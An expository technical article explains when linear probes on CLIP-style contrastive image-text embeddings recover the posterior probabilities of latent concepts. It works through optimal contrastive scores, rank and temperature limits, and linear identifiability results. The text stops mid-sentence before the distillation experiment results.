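# When linear probes of contrastively trained image-text encoders recover the posterior over latent concepts

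## Contrastive encoders, latent concepts and linear probes

A contrastive image-text model consists of two neural networks trained together. The image encoder f turns an image x into a vector f(x), and the text encoder g turns a caption y into a vector g(y) with the same number d of coordinates. These vectors are called embeddings. Training pulls f(x) and g(y) together when the caption belongs to the image and pushes them apart when it does not. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known model of this kind, CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes CLIP as the default vision component of multimodal language models.

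During training, the only description the encoders get of an image's contents is its caption, which may not mention a dog in the picture. Yet a linear classifier on top of the image features often recovers properties such as whether a dog is present, and Radford and colleagues found that CLIP outperformed the best publicly available ImageNet model in this kind of test. The classifier also outputs a probability, and it is much less obvious when this equals the true probability that the picture shows a dog.

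### Training on matched and mismatched pairs

Training proceeds in batches. A batch holds N images and their N captions, which makes N × N possible pairings: N matched ones, which really occurred together, and N² − N mismatched ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each contained a little over a billion mismatched pairings. For every pairing the model computes a score,

s(x, y) = f(x)·g(y) / τ,

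the inner product of the two embeddings divided by a positive number τ, the temperature. The scores then feed a set of multiple-choice problems. Given an image, which of the N captions came with it? Given a caption, which of the N images? A softmax turns N scores into N probabilities (exponentiate each score, then divide by the sum), and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that lands on the true partner:

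L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp s(x_i, y_i) / Σ_j exp s(x_i, y_j) ) + log( exp s(x_i, y_i) / Σ_j exp s(x_j, y_i) ) ]

Both sums run from 1 to N. The loss in one direction is called InfoNCE, and *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) calls the average of the two directions its symmetrised version. A model that gives every pairing the same score has a loss of log N, about 10.4 at CLIP's batch size. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the true partner approaches one.

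CLIP rescales every embedding to unit length, so the inner product of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them and lies between −1 and 1. With a temperature τ of 1, the model would assign the true caption a probability of only about 0.0002 even if that caption had cosine 1 with the image and the other 32,767 captions all had cosine −1, because the exponentials of 1 and −1 differ too little to offset the number of other captions. Dividing the cosines by a small τ widens their range. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07 and adjusted it during training, with a cap so that the cosines were never multiplied by more than 100.

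As data and encoder capacity grow, the score approaches the pointwise mutual information of image and caption, up to a term that depends only on the image (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning*).

### Concepts and their probabilities

Captions fit images because both depend on the same facts: what animal there is, where it stands, what the light is like. A latent concept c_k is one such fact, treated as an unobserved variable that helps generate both the image and the caption. A configuration c is one joint setting of all the concepts. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, set up a model of this sort for language models, where x is the text so far and y the next word. With an image for x and a caption for y, the formula carries over as it stands:

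p(x, y) = Σ_c p(x|c) p(y|c) p(c)

A configuration c is drawn with prior probability p(c), and the image and the caption are then generated from it separately, so any dependence between them comes from c. Liu and colleagues take the concepts to be discrete, with a finite number ℓ of configurations, which is the product of the number of values each concept can take. Two binary concepts give ℓ = 4, and twenty give more than a million. The concepts may depend on one another in any way, and the observed data need not determine them. For example, a writer's tone can shape a sentence without being recoverable from it.

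The posterior p(c|x) is the probability of a configuration c given the image x, and by Bayes' rule it is proportional to p(x|c) p(c). Summing it over all configurations in which the animal is a dog gives the posterior of that single concept value, p(dog|x).

A small example is enough for most of what follows. Take a collection in which every picture shows either a dog or a cat, either outdoors or indoors, and all four combinations are equally common. One photograph is a bit blurred. For this image p(dog|x) = 0.9 and p(outdoors|x) = 0.8, and the two concepts are independent given the image, so the joint probabilities are products:

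| Configuration | Prior | Posterior | Log-odds against cat-indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, outdoors | 0.25 | 0.72 | 3.58 |
| dog, indoors | 0.25 | 0.18 | 2.20 |
| cat, outdoors | 0.25 | 0.08 | 1.39 |
| cat, indoors | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 |

The log-odds of one configuration against another is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the top entry is log(0.72/0.02) = log 36 = 3.58. The log-odds of dog against cat is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and that of outdoors against indoors is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Both numbers are also in the table, and they add up to 3.58, apart from rounding, because the two concepts are independent given the image. A posterior with this independence is called factorised. For a single binary concept, the log-odds is also called the logit, and 1/(1 + exp(−logit)) converts it back to a probability.

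The posterior for an image depends on the population the image is drawn from as well as on the image itself. If most dogs in a collection stood outdoors, a lawn behind a blurred animal would be evidence for a dog and would raise p(dog|x). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) describes the same effect in classifiers. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a classifier trained to detect one of the two properties could pick up the other. Relying on such a correlation is correct when estimating the posterior for the same collection, but it becomes an error when the classifier is applied to a collection with different proportions.

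### Linear probes and cross-entropy

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the frozen embeddings of a finished model to predict one concept. The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers because they measure the network at many places without changing it. The paper's probe computes softmax(Wh + b) from the features h and learns W and b from labelled examples. With two classes, only the difference between the two outputs matters, so the probe has one weight vector w and one offset w_0, and its log-odds for the concept given an embedding f(x) are w·f(x) + w_0. Fitting it is a convex problem, so there are no poor local minima. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of the paper's probes on unseen images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest block measured.

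Alain and Bengio trained their probes with cross-entropy but reported classification error for many experiments, reasoning that people often care about the error. The difference between cross-entropy and classification error matters a good deal for a question about probabilities.

Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If the true p(dog|x) is 0.9 for a set of images and a probe outputs q for all of them, its expected loss is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q). This is 0.325 at q = 0.9, 0.551 at q = 0.6 and 0.470 at q = 0.99, and setting the derivative to zero gives q = 0.9 as the only minimum. Statisticians call a loss strictly proper when only the true probability minimizes its expected value. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives the Brier score, a squared-error measure, as another example. Accuracy is not strictly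 proper, since all three values of q produce the label "dog", which is right nine times in ten.

A probe can be accurate and still give wrong probabilities only because its weights have the wrong scale. Doubling w and w_0 leaves every label the same, but it raises a log-odds of 2.20 to 4.39, which moves the probability from 0.9 to 0.988. Halving them instead lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.75. Cross-entropy training corrects this error, given enough data.

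It does not correct everything, because a linear probe can only output log-odds that are linear in the embedding. Suppose the embedding has a single coordinate, which equals 0, 1 or 2 equally often, and the true probabilities of a dog at these values are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. No straight line passes through the three log-odds. The probe with the lowest possible cross-entropy outputs about 0.27, 0.77 and 0.97. Its labels (cat, dog, dog) are the best possible, but all three probabilities are wrong, even with unlimited data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) warns that although the true probabilities minimise the loss over all possible predictors, even the global minimum over a restricted family may be miscalibrated. A predictor is calibrated if, for every p, the event happens a fraction p of the time among the inputs to which it gives probability p. This probe is miscalibrated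 because 90% of the inputs to which it gives 0.77 are dogs.

Calibration is a weaker property than returning the posterior. In the dog-and-cat collection, a probe that outputs 0.5 for every picture is calibrated because half the pictures show dogs, but it also outputs 0.5 for the blurred photograph, where the posterior is 0.9. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) makes the general point by splitting the expected loss of a proper scoring rule into a calibration part and a remainder, of which only the calibration part is zero for every calibrated predictor.

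The favourable case is the one in which the true probabilities lie inside the family that the classifier can express. Then, as *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) uses in a proof, they are the unique minimiser of the expected cross-entropy. For a linear probe this puts the whole burden on the embedding. Write 1 for one value of the binary concept c_k and 0 for the other. Is there a weight vector w and an offset w_0 such that

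w·f(x) + w_0 = log [ p(c_k = 1 | x) / p(c_k = 0 | x) ]   for every x?

For the concept "dog", the left side would have to equal 2.20 for the blurred photograph, and the same w and w_0 would have to give the right value for every other picture. If such w and w_0 exist, a probe trained on enough labelled examples will recover the posterior probabilities, but if they don't, more labels will not help.

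### Two lines of research

Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that an unknown function mixed some hidden variables into the observations, and tries to undo the mixing. The observations alone are never enough to do this for general nonlinear functions, a result that Daunhawer and colleagues trace to Hyvärinen and Pajunen in 1999. Later work made recovery possible with extra information, such as a second view of the same hidden variables, and a caption is a second view of what an image shows. But recovery up to an arbitrary invertible function would still be of little use to a linear probe. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that the remaining ambiguity is only linear for models built from a softmax over inner products. Two such models with the same output probabilities have embeddings related by an invertible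 matrix, provided that the embeddings on the other side of the inner product vary in enough directions (the diversity condition). Contrastive training does not guarantee recovery in every case, though. According to *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), the objective can even disfavor encoders that preserve the geometry of the hidden variables when the matched pairs vary too little.

The linear representation hypothesis, which grew out of work on trained networks, holds informally that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in their embedding space. Park and colleagues separate three readings. On the subspace reading, pairs that differ in the same concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", differ by parallel vectors. On the intervention reading, adding a suitable vector changes one concept without changing the others. On the measurement reading, which concerns probes,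 the log-odds of a concept value are a linear function of the embedding, as in the equation above.

Researchers dispute how far the hypothesis holds, partly because they mean different things by it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, on which all features are linear, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as language models that represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature made a large difference in one of their cases, a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black against white stones reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against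 "your stone" reached 99%.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that a probe's weight vector and a displacement between two embeddings are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as d numbers. If an invertible matrix A changes every embedding from h to Ah, a displacement v becomes Av, but a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep its output the same. This new probe always exists because A is invertible. Combined with the result of Roeder and colleagues, this means the answer to the question about w is the same for all equally good models of that family where the diversity condition holds.

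Some work combines these two lines of research by studying what can be recovered despite the linear ambiguity. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) considers supervised classifiers where the true label probabilities are a softmax of linear functions of the hidden variables. It finds that the best encoder under cross-entropy recovers the label-relevant part of those variables up to linear mixing. Liu and colleagues replace the hidden variables with the log posterior over configurations, and study next-word predictors, whose softmax directly models p(y|x). A contrastively trained pair of encoders provides only a score, so the argument for images and captions must first establish what that score measures.

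## The score that contrastive training converges to

The batch loss depends on which N pairs happen to share a batch, so the first step is to let N grow without limit. In the image-to-caption direction, the loss for one matched pair is log Σ_j exp s(x, y_j) − s(x, y). This equals log N, which training cannot change, plus the same expression with the sum replaced by an average over the batch. As N grows, the average approaches the expectation over all captions, which leaves

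L(s) = E_(x,y) [ log E_y' exp s(x, y') − s(x, y) ]

Here (x, y) is a matched pair, and y' is a caption drawn from the whole collection without regard to x.

### The minimum of the one-directional loss

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, identify every score that minimises this loss. Their proof turns the scores into probabilities. For a fixed image x, define

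q(y|x) = p(y) exp s(x, y) / Z(x),   with Z(x) = E_y' exp s(x, y')

Dividing by Z(x) makes q a probability distribution over captions. Now compare it with the true distribution:

log [ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ] = log [ p(y|x) / p(y) ] − s(x, y) + log Z(x)

Average both sides over matched pairs. The left side becomes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p, averaged over images. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. On the right, the first term averages to the mutual information I(x; y), which is the mean PMI of matched pairs, and the other two terms add up to L(s). Rearranged, this gives

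L(s) = −I(x; y) + E_x KL( p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x) )

The mutual information belongs to the data, so training can only reduce the KL term. If the mutual information is finite, the loss reaches its minimum exactly when q(y|x) = p(y|x), which means

s(x, y) = log [ p(y|x) / p(y) ] + a(x)

The first term is the PMI, since p(y|x)/p(y) is the same ratio as p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)). The offset a(x) can be any function of the image, because adding the same number to all of an image's scores multiplies exp s(x, y) and Z(x) by the same factor and leaves q unchanged. Li, Wei and colleagues define the score before division by the temperature, as the inner product f(x)·g(y), which converges to τ·log[p(y|x)/p(y)] + a(x).

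Suppose that every caption in the dog-and-cat collection names both the animal and the place. There are then four captions, and for the blurred photograph the numbers are:

| Caption | Share of the collection | Probability given the photograph | PMI | Score if a(x) = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, outdoors | 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.06 | 6.06 |
| dog, indoors | 0.25 | 0.18 | −0.33 | 4.67 |
| cat, outdoors | 0.25 | 0.08 | −1.14 | 3.86 |
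| cat, indoors | 0.25 | 0.02 | −2.53 | 2.47 |

The last two columns give the same loss.

An infinite batch simplifies the proof, but the optimal score is the same for a batch of two pairs as for a batch of 32,768. Given an image and N captions, one of which is its true partner, Bayes' rule assigns caption j the probability r_j / Σ_k r_k, where r_j = p(y_j|x)/p(y_j). The softmax outputs these probabilities for every possible set of captions only if the score is log r plus an offset a(x).

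Good retrieval is weak evidence that a trained score is close to this optimum. Li, Wei and colleagues measure retrieval by the probability that a true caption outscores a random one, and they prove that the shortfall from the best possible value is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. (Their formula also contains τ, which cancels when the score includes the division by τ.) An excess loss of 0.005 therefore lowers this probability by at most 0.1. Good retrieval does not guarantee a small excess loss, however, for the same reason that an accurate probe can output wrong probabilities. Doubling every score doesn't change retrieval, but it raises the probability of "dog, outdoors" for the photograph from 0.72 to 0.93.

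### Removing the offset

The same proof with x and y exchanged shows that the caption-to-image half of CLIP's loss is minimised exactly when the score equals PMI + b(y), where b can be any function of the caption. PMI minimises both halves, so any minimiser of their sum must minimise each half. The score must then equal both PMI + a(x) and PMI + b(y), so a(x) = b(y) for every image and caption, which is possible only if both equal the same constant. This assumes that no image-caption pair is impossible, since PMI would be minus infinity there. The constant can take any value, because adding it to every score leaves the softmax unchanged in both directions.

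SigLIP, a variant of CLIP, replaces the multiple-choice problems with a yes-or-no question about whether each image and caption occurred together. Matched pairs have density p(x,y) and mismatched pairs have density p(x)p(y). If both kinds of pair are equally common, the log-odds of a match is log [ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ], which is the PMI. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so the best score is the PMI with no free term, as Li, Ying and colleagues note. In a batch with N − 1 mismatched pairs for every matched one, all weighted equally, the best score falls to PMI − log(N − 1), but a single bias added to every score can absorb the difference.

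### The rank limit

So far the score could be any function of the image and the caption, but a real model computes it as an inner product of d-dimensional vectors. For a finite collection, the PMI values form a matrix with one row per image and one column per caption. The model's scores form a matrix of the same shape, which is the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows, so its rank is at most d. The model therefore cannot reproduce a PMI matrix of higher rank unless adding the free offset lowers the rank to d or less.

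In the dog-and-cat collection, suppose that the two concepts are independent given each image, as they were for the blurred photograph. Let u(x) be the log-odds of dog, v(x) the log-odds of outdoors, and m(x) the PMI of the image with the caption "cat, indoors". Then

PMI(x, y) = u(x)·[y names a dog] + v(x)·[y says outdoors] + m(x)

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. For the photograph, 2.20 + 1.39 − 2.53 = 1.06, which is the table's value for "dog, outdoors". The PMI table has rank 3 however many different images there are, and f(x) = (u(x), v(x), m(x)) reproduces it. The one-directional loss needs only two coordinates, because a(x) = −m(x) removes the third term, and in general a free offset lets d coordinates cover a PMI table of rank d + 1. Two-directional training allows only a constant, which does not cancel m(x), so here it needs all three.

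If captions name all of twenty binary concepts of this kind, 21 coordinates would be enough for more than a million captions. The rank can be as large as the number of captions when the concepts are not independent given the image.

When the rank exceeds d, the model has to approximate. The singular value decomposition writes a table as a sum of terms, each a function of the image times a function of the caption, in order of decreasing weight, and the first d terms give the closest table of rank d in squared error. Li, Ying and colleagues carry this over to continuous inputs:

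PMI(x, y) = Σ_i √λ_i ψ_i(x) φ_i(y),   λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ ...

The average of ψ_i ψ_j over images is zero for i ≠ j, and the same holds for the φ_i over captions. The λ_i are the eigenvalues of an operator built from the similarity K(x, x') = E_y[PMI(x, y) PMI(x', y)], which is large when the same captions are unusually common, or unusually rare, for both images. Stopping after d terms leaves a mean squared error of λ_(d+1) + λ_(d+2) + ....

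Their theorem turns this squared error into a bound on the loss. It assumes that the inputs come from compact sets, that PMI is continuous, that the ratio p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)) never exceeds some number α, and that the truncated sum stays between −B and B. With the temperature included in the score, the smallest excess loss that d-dimensional encoders can reach is then at most

(α/2) e^(2B) Σ_(i>d) λ_i

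The proof follows the loss along a straight line from the PMI to the truncated sum. The slope is zero at the PMI, and the curvature along the line is the variance of the truncation error under q, the caption distribution that the scores imply. The excess loss therefore grows with the square of the error. The factors α and e^(2B) come from replacing the variance under q with the variance under p(y).

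If α = 100 and B = log 100, these factors multiply the tail by 500,000, so the bound is informative only for a tiny tail. Continuity on a compact set also keeps PMI finite everywhere, which excludes collections where some captions are impossible for some images.

The theorem is more useful for showing how the required dimension grows. If the eigenvalues decay like i^(−γ) with γ > 1, the excess loss is at most of order (d + 1)^(1−γ)/(γ − 1), so reducing it to ε takes about ε^(−1/(γ−1)) coordinates. Reducing the excess loss tenfold takes about 3 times as many coordinates for γ = 3, 10 times as many for γ = 2, and 100 times as many for γ = 1.5. Li, Ying and colleagues suggest that a few hundred coordinates work in practice because PMI is smooth and the data have few underlying meanings. In the simplest case, where one hidden class generates each pair and the image reveals it, the rank is at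 most the number of classes. Li, Ying and colleagues illustrate the decay on a Gaussian mixture, so how fast the eigenvalues decay for photographs and captions remains an empirical question.

*Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Stuart and Wolf, 2026) proves that, if d may grow, a pair of encoders like CLIP's can approximate any joint distribution of two modalities as closely as desired, under mild regularity conditions. (With three or more modalities, the usual sum of pairwise scores cannot.) Li, Ying and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the contrastive loss with standard neural networks, assuming only that the mean absolute PMI of matched pairs is finite. But d may have to grow quickly. For ten-dimensional images and captions and a PMI that is only Lipschitz continuous, their general guarantee needs 32 times as many coordinates each time the error is halved.

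### Which errors the loss penalises

If a model cannot represent the PMI, the scores that minimize its loss generally differ from the first d terms of the decomposition. By the identity derived above, the excess loss is the average KL divergence between p(·|x) and q(·|x). Training therefore minimizes this divergence, while truncating the decomposition minimizes squared error.

For the blurred photograph, lowering the score of "dog, outdoors" by 2 raises the loss by 0.466. Lowering the score of "cat, indoors" by 2 raises it by only 0.023, although both errors have the same squared error and change the log-odds between the two captions by the same amount. Underestimating the score of a caption that rarely accompanies the image has little effect on the loss. Overestimating it has a larger effect, and raising the score of "cat, indoors" by 2 adds 0.080. A model with a low loss can therefore be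 far off on the log-odds of unlikely captions, and a probe that reads log-odds from the embedding may have the same error.

### Unit-length embeddings and the temperature

With unit-length embeddings, every score lies between −1/τ and 1/τ, so the scores cannot represent a set of PMI values that spans more than 2/τ. The four values for the photograph span 3.58, which requires τ below 0.56. CLIP's scores can span about 29 at its starting temperature of 0.07 and 200 at its temperature limit. This is enough for high PMI values, because the PMI of a pair is at most −log p(y), or 19.8 for a caption that makes up one in 400 million. PMI goes to minus infinity as a pair becomes impossible, which no positive temperature can cover, but a score of −100 makes the caption so improbable that the effect on the loss is negligible.

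Unit length also restricts the geometry, since an encoder can no longer express anything by making a vector longer. Li, Ying and colleagues show that two extra coordinates make up for this. Write the D-term truncated PMI as F(x)·G(y), choose positive numbers r and t with rt = τ, and set

f(x) = ( r F(x), √(1 − r²|F(x)|²), 0 )
g(y) = ( t G(y), 0, √(1 − t²|G(y)|²) )

Both vectors have length 1. The added coordinates contribute nothing to the inner product, so it equals τ F(x)·G(y), and dividing by τ gives the truncated PMI exactly. A 512-dimensional embedding can represent 510 terms this way. The paper's printed condition bounds each coordinate of rF and tG by 1, but the square roots are real only if the lengths of these vectors are at most 1. So τ can be at most 1 divided by the product of the greatest lengths of F and G. With the three-term formula for the dog-and-cat collection, the blurred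 photograph alone requires τ below about 0.16, well under the limit of 0.56 set by the range of PMI.

When training also adjusts the temperature, the temperature may keep falling. *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (Gui, Ma and Ma, 2025) studies the case where both inputs reveal some shared variables exactly. In its synthetic example, two 20-dimensional inputs have two coordinates in common and are otherwise independent noise. The encoders had three output dimensions, but the estimated intrinsic dimension of the learned embeddings was 2, and the temperature converged to zero. (The similarity measure divides the inner product by the average lengths of the embeddings, a looser constraint than unit length.) The mutual information of such data is infinite, so the loss has no finite minimum at which the score could converge. With a lower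 limit on the temperature, like CLIP's, the score converges to a finite value.

A low temperature also weakens theoretical guarantees for finite data. Li, Wei and colleagues bound the gap between the loss on a sample and the loss on the full population by terms of order 1/√n and 1/√m, for n matched pairs and m shared negative examples. The second term carries a factor e^(4B/τ), where B now bounds the inner product. For cosines at CLIP's lowest temperature this factor is e^400, so the bound gives a rate but no usable guarantee. They also trained CLIP models on 6, 10 and 14 million pairs with varying numbers of negatives. Performance on zero-shot classification and retrieval improved as m grew, then levelled off at a value of m that rose almost in proportion to n. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores.

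## The diversity condition and uniqueness up to a linear map

Training constrains only the scores, and many encoders produce the same scores. If M is an invertible d × d matrix, replacing every f(x) by Mf(x) and every g(y) by (M⁻¹)ᵀg(y) changes the embeddings but none of the inner products. More data cannot remove this ambiguity. Roeder and colleagues proved that the scores determine the image encoder up to an invertible linear map if the diversity condition holds.

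### The theorem and its proof

The diversity condition requires d + 1 anchor captions y_0, y_1, ..., y_d whose embedding differences g(y_j) − g(y_0) are linearly independent. If these d differences are the columns of a square matrix L, the condition is that L has an inverse. (Roeder and colleagues let each difference have its own pair of captions. This comes to the same thing, because g(y) − g(y') is the difference between g(y) − g(y_0) and g(y') − g(y_0).)

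Now take a second model, f' and g', which gives every caption the same probability as the first model does, for every image. To keep the formulas short, let f(x) include the division by the temperature. The probability of a caption is p(y) exp s(x, y) / Z(x), so Z(x) cancels in the ratio of two captions' probabilities, and so does any offset a(x). The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two scores plus log [p(y_j)/p(y_0)], which is the same for both models. Hence

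f(x)·[g(y_j) − g(y_0)] = f'(x)·[g'(y_j) − g'(y_0)]

for every image and every anchor caption. In matrix form this is Lᵀf(x) = L'ᵀf'(x), where L' contains the second model's differences for the same captions. Multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives

f(x) = M f'(x),   with M = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L'ᵀ

M depends only on the anchor captions, so the same matrix works for every image.

The formula gains a constant vector if the two models are trained on collections with different caption frequencies. Suppose the second collection contains the same images in different proportions, so that p(y|x) stays the same but p(y) changes. Each of the d equations then gains a term k_j that does not depend on the image, and the result becomes f(x) = M f'(x) + (Lᵀ)⁻¹k. A linear probe can absorb this vector in its offset w_0.

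So far the proof has used only the inverse of L. M is invertible exactly when L' is, and equal probabilities alone do not ensure that. If all of the first model's image embeddings lay on a line, for example, the second model could drop every caption coordinate that this line never touches. Roeder and colleagues simply assume that both L and L' are invertible. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, instead require the image embeddings f(x) of the first model to span the whole space as well. Since every f(x) is M times some vector, M must then have rank d, so it has an inverse. (If there is a constant vector, the differences between image embeddings have to span the space.) The caption side follows by substituting f(x) = M f'(x) into the equation for score differences:

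g'(y) − g'(y_0) = Mᵀ[g(y) − g(y_0)]   for every caption y

For the image-to-caption loss in the dog-and-cat collection, one optimal model has f(x) = (u(x), v(x)), where u and v are the log-odds of dog and of outdoors. For the blurred photograph, this is (2.20, 1.39). Another optimal model has f'(x) = (u(x) + v(x), u(x) − v(x)), which is (3.58, 0.81) for the same photograph. M then has rows (½, ½) and (½, −½). A probe for "dog" has weights (1, 0) on the first model and (½, ½) on the second, and outputs 2.20 for the photograph on both.

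### When captions vary too little

The condition requires at least d + 1 captions, where d is the embedding dimension. A classifier with ten classes can therefore satisfy it only if d is at most 9. A 512-dimensional image-text model needs 513 captions, and its training data contains millions. Even a large number of captions could have embeddings that lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, but Roeder and colleagues consider this a minor concern for neural networks. Choices of d + 1 embeddings whose differences are linearly dependent form a set of measure zero, so random initial weights produce them with probability zero.

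This argument applies better at the start of training than at the end. With CLIP's two-directional loss, the optimal image encoder for the dog-and-cat collection was f(x) = (u(x), v(x), m(x)). In the matching caption embedding, the first coordinate is 1 or 0 for dog, the second is 1 or 0 for outdoors, and the third is always 1. The differences between caption embeddings therefore span only two of the three dimensions. Every optimal model with three coordinates has the same defect, whatever its initial weights, because the scores have rank 3 and so determine both encoders up to a linear map.

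This example shows that the two-directional loss can make the embedding unique even when the diversity condition fails. The loss fixes the scores themselves up to a single constant, so the proof can use the captions' embeddings instead of their differences. The proof then requires d captions with linearly independent embeddings, such as (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) in the example. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues prove this form of the theorem in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), for two models whose scores agree on a set of anchor images and anchor captions.

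Even when L is invertible, its inverse can be useless in practice. Suppose that d = 2 and the captions are so repetitive that their embeddings vary by 1 along the first coordinate but by only 0.01 along the second. If the two anchor differences are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), the second coordinate of f(x) equals 100 times the gap between the two score differences. An error of 0.1 in one score difference then moves this coordinate by 10. In general, inverting L can magnify an error by up to 1/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of L, the shortest length to which L maps any vector of length 1. In this example, 1/σ is about 141.

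Marconato and colleagues work out what stays unique when the diversity condition fails. The caption probabilities depend only on the inner products of f(x) with caption differences, so any part of f(x) that is perpendicular to all of these differences has no effect on the probabilities. Neither does any part of a caption difference that is perpendicular to all image embeddings. They show that, once these parts are projected out, two models have the same output probabilities if and only if invertible linear maps connect what remains. The theorem also covers models with different numbers of coordinates, because the remaining part has the same dimension in all models with the same probabilities.

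The rest of the embedding can be anything. If training uses only the image-to-caption loss, the third coordinate of (u, v, m) could hold m(x), the time of day, or random noise without changing the loss, so a probe for the time of day would succeed on one optimal model and fail on another. Similarly, the unit-length encoders from the previous section always set one coordinate of the caption embeddings to zero, so the corresponding image coordinate could change sign from one image to the next without affecting any score.

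Marconato and colleagues say that a language model can be linearly probed for a question, such as "Is the text written in English?", if a linear softmax on a text's embedding gives the same probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model gives when the question follows the text. They derive this property from a stronger one, in which a linear function plus a constant maps the relevant part of the text's embedding to the relevant part of the embedding of the text with the question. Under the diversity condition, the stronger property holds for all models with the same next-word distribution or for none of them. Without this condition, the result still holds if the property involves only the effective parts of the embeddings.

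### Models that agree only approximately

The theorem applies only to models with exactly the same probabilities, which two trained models never have. Closeness in KL divergence, which the contrastive loss controls, does not guarantee that their representations are close to linear maps of each other. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this for softmax models with a fixed set of labels, which correspond to the captions here.

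The construction places the first model's label embeddings in different directions at the same distance ρ from the origin. Each input's embedding makes its smallest angle with the embedding of its most likely label. In the second model, the labels are shuffled among the same positions, and each input's embedding moves with its most likely label, keeping its length and its angle to that label's embedding. As ρ grows, both models assign almost all the probability for each input to the same label, so the KL divergence between them goes to zero. But the input embeddings do not depend on ρ, and for some shuffles no linear map turns the first model's input embeddings into the second's.

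Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair and measured similarity by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if an invertible linear map connects two sets of embeddings and 0 if they have no linear correlation. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. The two models differ in the log-odds among unlikely labels, where errors hardly affect the loss, as with the unlikely captions in the previous section.

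They also found shuffled arrangements in real classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. In one training run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation between them was 0.55. But the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, so the pair shows only that models with similar test losses can have different embeddings, a weaker claim than the theorem's.

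To get a positive result, Nielsen and colleagues replace KL divergence with a distance built from the variance of differences in log-probability. This distance counts unlikely labels as much as likely ones. If it equals ε, a dissimilarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 is at most 2dε, where d is the number of coordinates. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 for two coordinates and about 0.001 for 512. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, which is too large for the bound to be informative. On a synthetic task with two-dimensional inputs, the distance and the dissimilarity both fell as the networks grew from 16 to 256 units per layer, so large networks may come closer to the theorem than the worst case suggests.

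A simpler distance gives stronger results. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, take the root mean squared difference between two models' scores, after shifting each input's scores to have mean zero. They call this the logit distance, and write its square as D² here. It is always at least twice the KL divergence. In the other direction, if neither model gives any label a probability below p_min (and p_min is less than 1/3), then

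D² ≤ (4 (log p_min)² / p_min) · KL

With 100 labels, p_min is at most 0.01, so the factor is at least 8,500. A KL divergence of 0.001 then guarantees only that D² is below about 8.5. The dependence on 1/p_min is close to the best possible for bounds of this type. In a contrastive model, most captions are very improbable for a given image, so a low loss barely constrains the logit distance.

A small logit distance, on the other hand, does make the embeddings similar. The error of the linear map between the models, averaged over inputs and choices of anchors, is at most √(2d/(k − 1)) · D/σ. Here k is the number of labels and σ the smallest singular value of any anchor matrix, so repetitive captions weaken the guarantee just as they did above. (This bound assumes that every choice of anchors gives an invertible matrix.)

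Nielsen and colleagues also prove that if a linear probe on the first model gives a concept's exact probabilities, the best linear probe on the second model differs from them by a KL divergence of at most ½‖B‖²D². The matrix B expresses the first probe's weights as combinations of label embeddings, so it has to be large if that probe relies on a direction in which the label embeddings barely vary.

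Their experiments concern distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. One dataset, SUB, consists of synthetic pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes such as a crest colour. The teacher learned both the class and the attribute, with a ten-dimensional embedding. The students learned only from its class outputs, by minimizing either the KL divergence or the absolute or squared differences between scores. Linear probes then tried to read the attribute from each embedding:

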